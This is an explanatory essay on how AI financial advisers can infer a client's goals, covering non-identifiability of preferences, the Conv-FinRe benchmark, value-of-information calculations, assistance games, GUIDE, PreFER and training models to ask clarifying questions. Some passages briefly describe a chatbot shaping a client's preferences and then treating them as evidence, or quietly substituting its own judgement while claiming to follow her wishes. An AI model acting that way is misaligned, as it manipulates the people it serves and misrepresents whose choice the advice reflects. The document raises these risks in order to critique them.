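Even if an observer knew what a client would do in every situation, any set of goals could be paired with a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that produces the same behaviour. More than one explanation therefore fits a client who keeps half her money in shares.

| What she wants | How well she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Growth without large losses | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
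| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| Large losses without growth | As badly as the first client pursues the opposite, in reverse |

The last explanation makes the same predictions as the first, even though it sounds absurd, because it reverses both the goals and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The fourth is about as short as the first, because its program only adds the two reversals.

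They argue that the first explanation is longer than the second and third because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for the same goods depended on the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person's goals would have to include the size of this bias, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. In a short talk, Armstrong added that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational and every decision they ever made was the best possible. An adviser who preferred the simplest explanation could therefore end up assuming, as inverse optimisation does, that the client's decisions were the best possible, and would have no mistakes to correct.

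This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a good objection to it is that an intricate explanation can still be the shortest one if the behaviour is intricate. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, describing the goals and the imperfections might be the shortest way to describe what they do. Physicists have had great success preferring simple theories, even though any physical theory could be restated as a list of events. But the objection doesn't remove the fourth explanation, which can't be distinguished from the first by simplicity. An observer can rule it out by assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. That assumption is uncontroversial, but it is still an assumption about rationality, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

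*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more informative assumption, resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible ways to save time and effort. An observer using it can make allowances for hasty decisions and give more weight to those that took longer thought. The $156 cost in the 401(k) study reflects a similar idea, since staying with a default makes sense for someone who finds changing it a nuisance. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply. The assumption would also be hard to apply to a client who thinks hard for a month and then buys a bad fund because she misunderstood its fees.

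Asking a client about her goals doesn't avoid the theorem, because what she says is also behaviour. But it lets the adviser rely on a weaker assumption. It is easier to believe that clients who say they are saving for a house usually are than that their portfolios are optimal.

### A benchmark built on inferred goals

*Conv-FinRe*, the test of investment recommendations mentioned earlier, uses inverse optimisation to get a standard for judging recommendations other than investors' actual choices. Ten people filled in a questionnaire about their finances, experience and attitudes to risk, then used a trading simulator with ten large American stocks. The simulator covered a 30-day investment period with real prices from August and September 2025, and the benchmark includes 23 decisions by each person about which stock to buy.

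For each person, the researchers assumed that

utility of a stock = average return − λ × variance − γ × drawdown

All three quantities describe the previous seven days and compare the stock with the other nine. Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. The numbers λ and γ measure how much the person dislikes volatility and falls in price. The researchers also assumed that people choose with some randomness:

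P(choosing stock s) = exp(utility of s) / sum of exp(utility) over all ten stocks

With only two stocks, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers then fitted λ and γ to each person's choices, with a penalty on extreme values.

Next, they turned each person's questionnaire and choices into a conversation with three advisers. One adviser ranked stocks by the person's inferred utility, one by recent returns (momentum), and one by the risk terms alone. The tested model receives the questionnaire answers as dialogue, the earlier conversation and the recent market data, then ranks the ten stocks. Its input excludes the formula and the values of λ and γ, but includes past recommendations from the adviser that uses them, so it could score well by identifying which adviser to follow.

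The benchmark scores the ranking against the inferred utility and the person's actual choice. The utility score is higher when high-utility stocks are near the top, and its maximum is 1. The last two columns show rank correlations with two of the advisers.

| Model | Utility score | Ranked the actual choice first | Correlation with utility adviser | Correlation with momentum adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
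| Random order | 0.73 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.46 |

XuanYuan3, the finance-trained model, correctly predicted the most client choices, while Llama-3.3 had the highest utility score. The results across models only loosely fit the tension that *Conv-FinRe* describes between good advice and imitation. GPT-4o did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 predicted the fewest choices but did not have the best utility score.

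The researchers also compared each model's rankings with and without the earlier conversation. Including it improved the utility scores of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, and the gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were clearest in the first ten steps. It made little difference to GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3 did worse with it, apparently because they copied people's erratic choices instead of inferring a stable preference behind them.

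### Whether inferred utility can be the right answer

The utility and momentum columns are almost the same for every model. *Conv-FinRe* attributes this to rising and falling market trends, which made the two advisers agree. The utility formula also makes agreement likely, because its first term is last week's average return and the momentum adviser ranks stocks by recent returns. The formula in effect assumes that people expect last week's performance to continue. Someone who buys stocks after a fall because she expects a recovery would look like someone who doesn't mind falls. *Conv-FinRe* calls the utility ranking "rational", but it partly rewards a model for recommending last week's winners.

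The inferred utility is also less independent of people's choices than it sounds, because the researchers fitted λ and γ to each person's whole series of choices, including the ones that the tested model has to predict. Fitting two numbers to 23 choices averages out occasional mistakes, but a mistake that someone makes every time becomes part of her inferred utility. If she keeps buying volatile stocks because she doesn't understand volatility, her inferred utility will be that of someone who likes volatility or doesn't mind it.

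As a check, financial experts described the λ and γ of each of the ten participants in ordinary words, and each participant rated how well the description matched their own reasoning. The average rating was 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 9. This is encouraging, but people often accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate. The result would have been more convincing if participants had also rated a description of another participant and given it a much lower score.

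Even a perfect estimate of λ and γ would leave out the client's goal. The participants chose among ten companies' shares, with no option to hold cash, and the formula includes neither a purpose nor a date. If someone saving for a house and someone saving for retirement made the same choices, they would get the same utility, and the same advice would receive the benchmark's top score for both.

Inferred utility is more useful as a check on consistency than as ground truth. If a client who usually avoids volatile stocks asks for a very volatile one, an adviser has a reason to ask why. To use the estimate as ground truth, researchers would first have to show that it recovers goals they know from another source. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) notes that such validation remains limited in finance, especially for investors who differ from one another or have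 non-financial motives. Researchers know the true preferences of simulated investors, but they also set the rules by which those investors choose, so recovering the preferences doesn't show that the method works for real clients.

### When words and behaviour conflict

An adviser will sometimes find that a client's answers conflict with her account data. For example, a 35-year-old client might say she wants no risk but hold 80 percent of her retirement savings in shares.

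The case for following her words is that the money is hers and she will live with the result. She may also have reasons that don't appear in her accounts, such as an illness or a plan to stop working early. But her answer might be different next month, as the retest studies found, and by "no risk" she could mean that her balance must never fall or that she must not end up poor. If the adviser takes her literally and moves everything to cash, and cash returns 4 percentage points a year less than shares, she could expect about a third as much after thirty years as she would from shares.

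A client's holdings have the advantage that real money was at stake. If she kept her shares through a crash, that is better evidence that she can tolerate a loss than any questionnaire could provide. If her employer put her in a target date fund and she has never looked at it, we learn very little from the holding.

Inferring goals from a client's behaviour is also risky when the adviser has influenced that behaviour. A chatbot might recommend shares to a client and, after she buys them, treat her portfolio as evidence that she likes shares. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if developers judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences, they can't distinguish one that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want.

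The adviser could instead follow the preferences she has after an explanation. It could show her how far her savings might fall in a bad year and how much she might have at 65 with and without shares, then ask again. This corrects her mistakes about the facts and leaves the decision to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such informed preferences as a partial solution. But people's preferences can also change because their values drift or they get used to having little, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. A client can also have more than one considered wish, such as no losses this year and a comfortable old age, and *Constructive Alignment* points out that it is then unclear which has authority.

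The explanation a model gives a client can push her towards an answer. A chart of the worst year in a century makes cash look attractive, and a chart of thirty years' growth does the same for shares. A model could also skip the conversation and infer what she would want if she understood everything. That saves her time, but it replaces her judgement with the model's, while the advice is still presented as following her wishes.

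### When a client wants more risk than she can afford

The client with $60,000 presents the opposite problem if she needs $55,000 of it for a house in two years and wants to put it all in shares. Her words and behaviour may agree perfectly, and she may still want to after an explanation. Her risk capacity is $5,000. If shares could lose 40 percent over two years, and ignoring interest on the rest, she can afford to hold about 21 percent in shares:

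maximum share in stocks = 5,000 / (0.40 × 60,000) = 0.21

A professional norm would bar the adviser from recommending more than this, whatever the client says. The best argument for such a norm is that clients go to advisers partly because they can't judge these risks themselves, and a client who loses the deposit has no time to earn it back. The norm is also public, so a regulator can check whether an adviser followed it. Suitability rules already work partly this way.

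Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend norms of this kind for AI systems generally. They argue that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of satisfying one person's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They point out that much preference feedback already works like this, since raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it.

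A norm can be wrong, however, and can build the industry's habits or interests into every recommendation. It also overrides an adult's decision about her own money. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the man is certain to fall and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only might fall, Mill thought he should be warned and then decide for himself. Holding shares for two years is like the second case, because they would probably beat cash.

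Mill's argument is weaker against an adviser than against someone who controls the client's money. An adviser who declines to recommend shares leaves the client free to buy them elsewhere, so risk capacity seems a reasonable limit on what a model recommends, even to people who would object to limiting what clients may buy. This limit justifies recommending less risk than a client wants, but not more. A wealthy client who dislikes losses doesn't have to hold shares just because she could afford to lose money on them.

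The appropriate norm also depends on the model's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant puts a person's values before her immediate requests, but helps her with a hard choice without claiming to know which option is best. A financial adviser, however, normally has to recommend something. Some users of a general chatbot that answers questions about money may expect an assistant, while others expect an adviser.

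The adviser can't calculate the client's risk capacity without knowing her goal, and risk capacity doesn't show what that goal should be. If she would accept a cheaper flat that needs a deposit of $45,000, she can afford to lose $15,000 and could hold about 63 percent in shares. If she would wait ten years for the house, the limit would be different. Her wish to take more risk than the deposit allows may be a sign that the house matters less to her than she said, so the adviser should ask how firm the date and price are before telling her she can't afford the risk.

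## Which question is worth asking, and when should the adviser stop?

An adviser who isn't sure of a client's goal can nearly always ask another question. But questions take time and effort, and some clients will give up before they get any advice. To judge whether a question is worth the trouble, the adviser can work out its value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the adviser hears the answer before deciding:

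value of information = sum over answers of P(answer) × (best expected score after that answer) − best expected score without asking

The client with $60,000 has a 0.6 probability of saving for a house and a 0.4 probability of saving for retirement. If the adviser doesn't ask which, the best choice is the balanced fund, which scores 7. If she always names her goal correctly, asking raises the score to 10, so the question is worth 3 points.

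Suppose instead that her answer is right 80 percent of the time. She will say "house" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If she does, the probability that she is saving for a house is 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, and cash has an expected score of 8.6. If she says "retirement", the probability that she means it is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, and shares have an expected score of 7.3, just ahead of the balanced fund. The average of these two scores, weighted by how often she gives each answer, is 8, so the question is worth 1 point.

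| How often her answer is right | Advice after "house" | Advice after "retirement" | Expected score | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Balanced fund | Balanced fund | 7 | 0 |
| 75% | Cash | Balanced fund | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 80% | Cash | Shares | 8 | 1 |
| 90% | Cash | Shares | 9 | 2 |
| 100% | Cash | Shares | 10 | 3 |

These gains assume that the adviser knows how reliable the answers are. An adviser who trusts every answer gets a score of 10 times the share of answers that are right. If only 60 percent are right, the score is 6, which is lower than the adviser would have scored without asking.

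The adviser should ask only if the gain outweighs the downsides for the client, with both measured on the same scale. The downsides include the time and effort she spends answering, any reluctance to discuss the subject, and the risk that she leaves. If one client in eight gave up when the question appeared, and we scored getting no advice as 0, the 80 percent question would add nothing, because 7/8 × 8 = 7, the same score as not asking.

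### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the advice

A question has no value if every answer leads to the same recommendation, even if it removes a lot of uncertainty. Researchers often measure uncertainty in bits, where a question with two equally likely answers removes one bit if the answers are reliable. Suppose the client is equally likely to have saved the $60,000 or inherited it, and the source of the money has nothing to do with her goal. Asking about the source removes 1 bit but gains 0 points, while asking whether she is saving for a house or retirement removes 0.97 bits and gains 3 points. A model that picked questions by how much uncertainty they remove would ask about the source first.

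Uncertainty about the client's preferences may not affect the recommendation. If the adviser already knows that cash suits her best, it makes no difference whether she would rank the balanced fund or shares second.

### Planning several questions

The answer to one question can change which question is worth asking next. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) therefore treats the whole interview as one decision problem. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of acting step by step without seeing the full situation. The hidden part here is the client's utility function (how much she values each outcome), which stays the same during the interview. At each step the adviser either asks a question, which carries a penalty in the model, or makes a recommendation, which ends the interview.

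The adviser's belief gives a probability to each possible utility function. In the house-or-retirement case there are only two, one for each goal. After each answer, the adviser updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the chance that a client with that goal would give that answer, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the adviser compares two amounts:

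value of recommending now = best expected score under the current belief

value of asking = average value of the belief after the answer − cost of the question

The adviser should stop asking when recommending now is worth at least as much as asking the best question. The value of asking includes the value of later questions, so a question can be worthwhile because of the follow-up it makes possible.

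Suppose the adviser can ask about the goal in several ways, and each answer is right 80 percent of the time, with errors independent of the others. Each question subtracts 0.6 points from the score. If the client first says "house", cash already scores 8.6 and another question would raise that by only 0.3, so the adviser should stop. If she first says "retirement", shares score only 7.3 and another question would raise that by 1.1, so the adviser should ask it. If she says "retirement" again, the probability that this is her goal rises to 0.91, and the adviser should recommend shares. If she says "house" the second time, the two answers cancel out, and the probability that her goal is a house returns to 0.6. A fixed number of questions would be too many after a first answer of "house" or too few after a first answer of "retirement".

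Many systems choose questions greedily because planning every possible interview takes a lot of computation. They ask whichever question is most valuable by itself, and stop when no single question is useful enough to justify asking. This fails when questions are useful only in combination.

For example, suppose a client is equally likely to be investing for a house, her daughter's university fees, her own retirement, or a legacy for her children. Each purpose has its own best investment, which scores 10 for that purpose and 0 for the others, and a balanced fund scores 7 for all of them. The adviser can ask whether she needs the money soon and whether it is for herself. One answer leaves two possible purposes, so a specialised investment would have an expected score of 5, and the balanced fund is still best. Neither question improves the expected score by itself, but together they identify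 the purpose and raise the score to 10. If each question deducts 0.5 from the score, a greedy adviser, who judges each question on its own, asks nothing and scores 7, while one who plans ahead asks both and scores 9.

Boutilier gives a similar example with six risky options and a safe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the safe option is worth about 0.75 and the right risky one about 0.95. One question can at best narrow the client's possible preferences to two, which leaves the best risky option worth only about 0.73, so the greedy method takes the safe option without asking anything. The planned interview finds a better option after two or three questions, with 0.02 deducted for each. A greedy financial adviser could recommend balanced funds too often for the same reason.

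Planning ahead was difficult in practice, though. Most of the training for a problem with only four outcomes took over three hours on a computer of the time, and the approximations often made the program loop or ask nonsensical questions. In the example with four purposes, looking just one follow-up ahead would be enough and would require far less computation.

### Learning a goal while helping

In an interview, the client only answers questions. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed a broader model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the simplest kind of assistance game. In this model, the client and the assistant share a goal that only the client knows, and both act while the assistant is still learning it.

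On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compares assistance games with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. A robot that inferred a reward from a person's morning routine and adopted it as its own might try to drink coffee, whereas in an assistance game it would make coffee for the person. The ordinary method also assumes that people behave as if nobody is watching. But a client who knows that a model learns from her account might explain an unusual purchase, or choose an investment partly to show what she wants.

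*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) finds that this kind of teaching can be much more efficient than learning by imitation. It can also fail very badly if the assistant misreads it. For example, a client might reject a balanced fund because she wants less risk, and the assistant might conclude that she wants more.

Rohin Shah and co-authors argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an assistant can do better by learning the goal while it acts than by first learning a reward function and then maximising it. One reason is that it can start with steps that suit every likely goal. If the $60,000 is in an account that pays no interest, an adviser can suggest a savings account today and ask about the house next week. The assistant can also skip questions that turn out not to matter. Suppose retirement savers also need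 to say which industries they object to owning, and asking this question loses 0.5 points. Asking everyone at the start loses 0.5 points per client, while asking only those who turn out to be saving for retirement loses 0.2 on average. A questionnaire that branches after the first answer would reduce the loss by the same amount, so this is an argument against learning everything first rather than against questionnaires.

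A serious objection is that the adviser can learn only goals that its model includes. If a goal starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the client says. Suppose she has expensive credit card debt and would be best off repaying it, but the adviser's model includes only a house and retirement. More questions will make the adviser more confident in one of those two goals, and it will never advise her to repay the debt. Hadfield-Menell shows that an assistant whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. He also gives general conditions under which maximising a fixed, incomplete version of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. For instance, an adviser whose model included growth but not access to the money would lock her savings away for a tiny gain in growth.

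A larger set of possible goals is less likely to leave out the client's actual goal, but it still can. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. Its own environment has about 10^400, but even these could all be variations on a few themes that don't include what the client wants. An adviser can assign some probability to a goal outside the set and ask an open question to find out what it is.

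Assistance games also normally assume that the client knows her own goal, an assumption Benavoli and colleagues dispute. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes a version in which she is still learning which of several actions she likes, so her early choices are partly experiments. If she tries a share fund for a month, she may be finding out how she feels about losses. An assistant would then be wrong to treat the purchase as evidence of a settled taste for shares.

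Goals can also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, and they let the person's preference change between rounds. They measure regret against the best pair of strategies that the person and the assistant could have followed in hindsight. But they assume that each preference comes from a fixed set and that the person knows the current one.

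### Combining open questions with a utility model

*GUIDE* is a recent attempt to deal with the missing-goal problem in financial advice. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, use a language model to talk to the client and a separate mathematical model to keep track of her preferences. The mathematical model scores each portfolio k as

utility of portfolio k = sum over dimensions of weight × portfolio's score on that dimension

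A dimension is something a client might care about, such as safety, fees or sustainability. The system calculates a portfolio's score on each dimension from measured features such as volatility. The client's weights, or how much each dimension matters to them, are unknown, so the system keeps 200 guesses at the full set of weights, each with a probability. After each answer, the system raises the probability of the guesses that fit it and lowers the probability of the others.

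The interview starts with a discovery phase of at least two turns, in which the language model looks for dimensions that matter to the client. If she mentions something the list doesn't cover, the model can propose a new dimension, provided that the portfolios' features can measure it. The system then moves on to questions about which of two portfolios she prefers, which dimension matters more, and any firm rules she has, such as a limit on risk. It can return to discovery if a new dimension comes up. The client can write freely at any point, and the language model converts her words into evidence about the weights.

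The system chooses questions by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty about the client's ranking of the portfolios. This estimate ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the ranking, such as where her money came from. But it still counts uncertainty about which portfolio she would rank fortieth, even though that doesn't affect the recommendation. The system stops asking when the ranking has been stable for several turns and the top portfolio stays first after a few questions designed to change that.

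The researchers tested the system on five simulated investors, including an aggressive young investor and a cautious retiree. Another language model played each investor, using a hidden utility function. Every method chose from the same 75 portfolios, and the researchers ran 50 simulations per investor. The table shows average regret, which is the utility the client loses compared with the best available portfolio. OPEN is an earlier method that asks only for comparisons, and PEBOL is an earlier method that asks only yes-or-no questions.

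| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with either-or questions after discovery | GUIDE with all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

After five turns, the full system had much lower regret than the earlier methods, but its regret had doubled by turn 15. If a system interprets answers correctly, more answers can't make its advice worse on average, so the system must have misinterpreted some. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a rarely used type looked informative but made an already good estimate worse. They ran every method for 15 turns, but in normal use the stopping rule should end the interview before regret starts to rise.

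They also credit the early advantage partly to data from a survey of American investors, which gives the system a starting estimate for each type of client. Their results give little support to this. Without discovery, regret on the first turn was 0.444 with the survey data and 0.442 without it. Adding discovery lowered it to 0.279, so finding out what the client cares about seems to have helped much more than the survey data did.

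The comparison with earlier methods isn't entirely fair, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also tested plain language models that asked questions without a utility model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster than they did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three. The simulated investors had settled preferences, and their utility functions were weighted sums of portfolio features, much like the one GUIDE assumes. The test therefore doesn't show how GUIDE would cope with a client who is undecided or whose goal doesn't fit that formula.

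### Learning from reactions to a proposal

An adviser can propose an investment and see what the client thinks of it, instead of asking about preferences. In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) work out how much an automated adviser can learn this way. The adviser guesses the client's risk aversion and describes a suitable investment, for instance by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client scores how well it suits her and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The adviser then revises the guess and proposes again, until the client's score passes a threshold.

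In the main version of the model, as in Merton's rule, a client with twice the risk aversion should hold half as much in shares. The client's score falls steadily as the adviser's guess moves away from her true risk aversion in either direction. A given score therefore fits two levels of risk aversion, one above the guess and one below it, and her answer of "too cautious" or "too aggressive" shows which is right. If she scores without error, the adviser can calculate her risk aversion exactly from one score and one such answer.

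Real scores would be noisy, so Wang and Wong compare two ways of updating the guess. One uses only the latest score, and the other averages the risk aversion implied by all her scores so far. With averaging, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of scores, so halving it takes four times as many scores. In one simulated conversation with random shocks to the client's mood, using only the latest score led to a proposal rated 99.4 percent and then one rated 43.1 percent. With averaging, the corresponding proposals were rated 90.6 and 97.6 percent.

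These results depend on the client's errors cancelling out. If she consistently underestimates how far shares can fall, she will keep saying that the proposals are too cautious, and averaging her answers will make the adviser more confident in the wrong answer. The model also assumes that she accepts the adviser's market forecast. If she doesn't, the adviser can mistake her pessimism for risk aversion, as can happen with inverse optimisation. Wang and Wong give proofs and simulations, but no test with real clients.

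PreFER also estimates only one number. A client saving for a house may call a share fund "too aggressive" because she needs the money in two years, even though she is comfortable with risk. The adviser would give her safer investments, which is right for the deposit, but might then do the same with her pension, which is probably wrong. Asking "Why is it too aggressive?" would prevent this mistake.

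### Choosing a type of question

For the client with $60,000, the main types of question might look like this.

| Type | Example | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What would you like this money to do for you?" | Goals the adviser hadn't thought of | Clients leave things out, and answers can be vague |
| Either-or | "Is this for a house or for retirement?" | Which of two known possibilities is right | Misses every other possibility |
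| Scoring a proposal | "How well would a fund that could lose 15 percent in a bad year suit you?" | Whether a recommendation is roughly acceptable | Relies on her understanding the proposal |
| Concrete scenario | "You find the right house, but the fund has fallen by 30 percent. What would you do?" | What she would give up when goals conflict | She may act differently when it happens |

An either-or question provides at most one bit of information. An adviser would need up to five yes-or-no questions to identify one of the 17 goals on the Morningstar list, even if the client never made a mistake, while an open question could get the answer in one. But many people in the Morningstar study changed their answers after seeing the list, so an open question isn't enough by itself.

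Ordinary either-or questions also don't show how strongly a client prefers one option. Boutilier uses a version that does, called a standard gamble. The adviser asks the client whether she would rather have the balanced fund for certain or take a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best investment for her and a 30 percent chance of the worst. If she finds them equally good, the balanced fund is worth 7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 10. The adviser needs this number to calculate the value of other questions, but few clients would find the gamble question easy to answer.

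Describing a scenario is a more familiar way to ask the client how strong her preferences are. If she says she would wait for shares to recover, her date is flexible and she can take more risk than a fixed two-year deadline would allow. If she says she would lose the house and be miserable, the date and the amount are both firm. Her answer could also reveal something the adviser hadn't considered, such as parents who would lend her the difference.

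The *GUIDE* experiment is limited evidence for mixing question types. The version with every type of question was slightly ahead for the first five turns, but the version that used only either-or questions after discovery gave better advice later. A reasonable order would be an open question to find the possible goals, an either-or question if two of them call for different investments, and a scenario if the choice depends on how firm a goal is. The adviser can stop as soon as the remaining answers wouldn't change the advice. One clear question can also be more useful than two vague ones. In the house-or-retirement example, a single answer that is right 90 percent of the time gives an expected score of 9, compared with 8.6 for two answers that are each right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors.

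### When to ask again

A client's answers go out of date, so an adviser who manages her money for years also has to decide when to ask again. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models this decision for robo-advisers, which are automated portfolio managers. In the model, a client's risk aversion changes with her age, with the economy and markets, and with events in her life. The robo-adviser can see the first two kinds of change, but learns about events in her life only by consulting her.

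Consulting her constantly isn't ideal, because recent market returns bias her answers. After a good month she feels confident and understates her risk aversion, and after a bad one she exaggerates it. Good and bad months tend to average out over a longer period, so less frequent consultations are less biased. A simplified formula, which is not the one in the paper, shows the trade-off. If m is the number of months between consultations,

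expected squared error = B/m + S × m

B measures the bias from recent returns, and S measures how quickly the client's risk aversion changes for personal reasons. The error is smallest when the interval between consultations is m = √(B/S) months. If B is 36 and S is 1, the best interval is six months, with an error of 12. The error would be 37 with monthly consultations and 15 with yearly ones. Quadrupling B would double the best interval to a year, and quadrupling S would halve it to three months.

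Capponi and colleagues prove that their full model also has a single best frequency for a given level of bias. It is lower for clients who react more strongly to markets and higher for clients whose circumstances change faster. They note that the robo-adviser Wealthfront let clients change their risk score only once a month, and encouraged clients who tried to do so more than three times in a year to find another manager.

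They also consider whether the robo-adviser should follow a client who wants fewer stocks in a recession. In their model, stocks offer a better return for their risk in recessions, so selling them hurts performance. They suggest keeping the proportion of stocks constant as a middle ground. But they measure performance by return relative to risk, which doesn't account for whether a client can bear a loss. A client who has lost her job in the recession and needs her savings to pay the rent has a good reason to sell.

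In the model, an event in the client's life or a run of bad returns can trigger a consultation, as can a scheduled date. A chatbot with access to her accounts could ask about her plans when her salary stops or when she makes a large payment to a solicitor. A market crash is a good time to ask whether she still has her job and still needs the deposit on the same date, but not how much risk she likes, because her answer to that is most biased then.

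## How can a model be trained to ask?

Preference feedback usually teaches a language model to answer immediately, even when it should ask a question first. Suppose a rater compares two replies to "Where should I put $60,000?" One recommends a balanced fund and explains why, and the other asks whether the money is for a house or retirement. The rater will probably prefer the first, which looks complete, because the second contains no advice. Asking the question would improve the model's next reply, but the rater never sees that reply.

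Even a moderate preference for answers that look complete can nearly eliminate questions. If 70 percent of raters choose the recommendation over the question, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score 0.85 higher. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, policy training then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the recommendation rather than the question by about 4,800.

### What raters of single replies miss

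Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, compare what training maximises with what a user needs:

training: average of U(goal, request, one reply), over raters' guesses about the goal

user: average of U(goal, whole conversation), over users' real goals

U is the usefulness of the reply or conversation. One line uses the user's actual goals, while the other uses a rater's guess at them. Raters may also like long answers more than the users who have to read them. The lines also differ in whether they measure usefulness over a single reply or the whole conversation, and a clarifying question scores worse on a single reply because its benefit comes later.

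The researchers used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified more than 23 percent as missing important information. One, for example, was for parking "near 72nd St" but didn't name the city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't test whether training models on different kinds of feedback changed this behavior.

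Other models do ask questions, but often the wrong ones. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, gave a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, conversations in which a shopper refers to an item in a shop. It asked a question in 52 percent of the conversations that didn't need one, and asked none in 74 percent of those that did. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the basket or to help with something else.

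Herlihy and colleagues tried two ways to make GPT-4 ask questions without retraining it. In the first, they told it to ask about any important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer. A milder instruction, to consider whether it had enough information, changed little. The second method uses past conversations to choose the type of reply. A classifier labels each past reply as a direct answer, a hedge, a few questions, many questions or a refusal, and the system records how well the whole conversation turned out. For a new request, it finds the five most similar past requests and uses the type of reply that led to the best results for them.

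They tested both methods on film recommendations, with a simulated user who had up to four requirements and mentioned only some of them. Both methods did better than ordinary GPT-4 when the request was vague and about the same when it was complete. The second method did slightly better than the first. It scores a question by the result the question leads to, so if the records hold clients' own ratings of financial advice, clients' difficulty in judging that advice will also affect the scores.

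The film test penalized hedging, meaning a reply that gives a different answer for each case, because it averaged the score over every film in the reply, including those meant for users with other tastes. But a client can skip the parts of a reply that don't apply to her. "Cash if it's for a house in two years, shares if it's for retirement" answers the client with $60,000 whichever goal she has. Hedging is a strong alternative to asking when only two goals are likely, but with a dozen goals and several possible dates for each, the reply would be too long to read.

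### Judging a question by the advice it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025) keeps preference training but changes how the developer labels questions. According to M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the method simulates users who mean different things by the same request, and prefers the question whose answer best helps the model recover what each user meant. For the client with $60,000, it would go like this:

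1. The model writes several possible first replies.
2. For each reply that is a question, a user simulator answers it once as a house saver and once as a retirement saver.
3. The model gives its final advice after each answer.
4. A judge scores the advice against that saver's goal.
5. The developer labels the first reply with the best average score as preferred, and trains on the pairs as usual.

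| First reply | Score on its own | Final score, house saver (0.6) | Final score, retirement saver (0.4) | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put it in a balanced fund." | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "Where did the money come from?" | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "Is it for a house or for retirement?" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A rater who sees only the first reply prefers the balanced fund to a question about the client's goal or about where her money came from. If the rater looks one exchange ahead, the question about her goal beats the fund, but the question about the money's source only ties with it and would lose if there were any penalty for asking.

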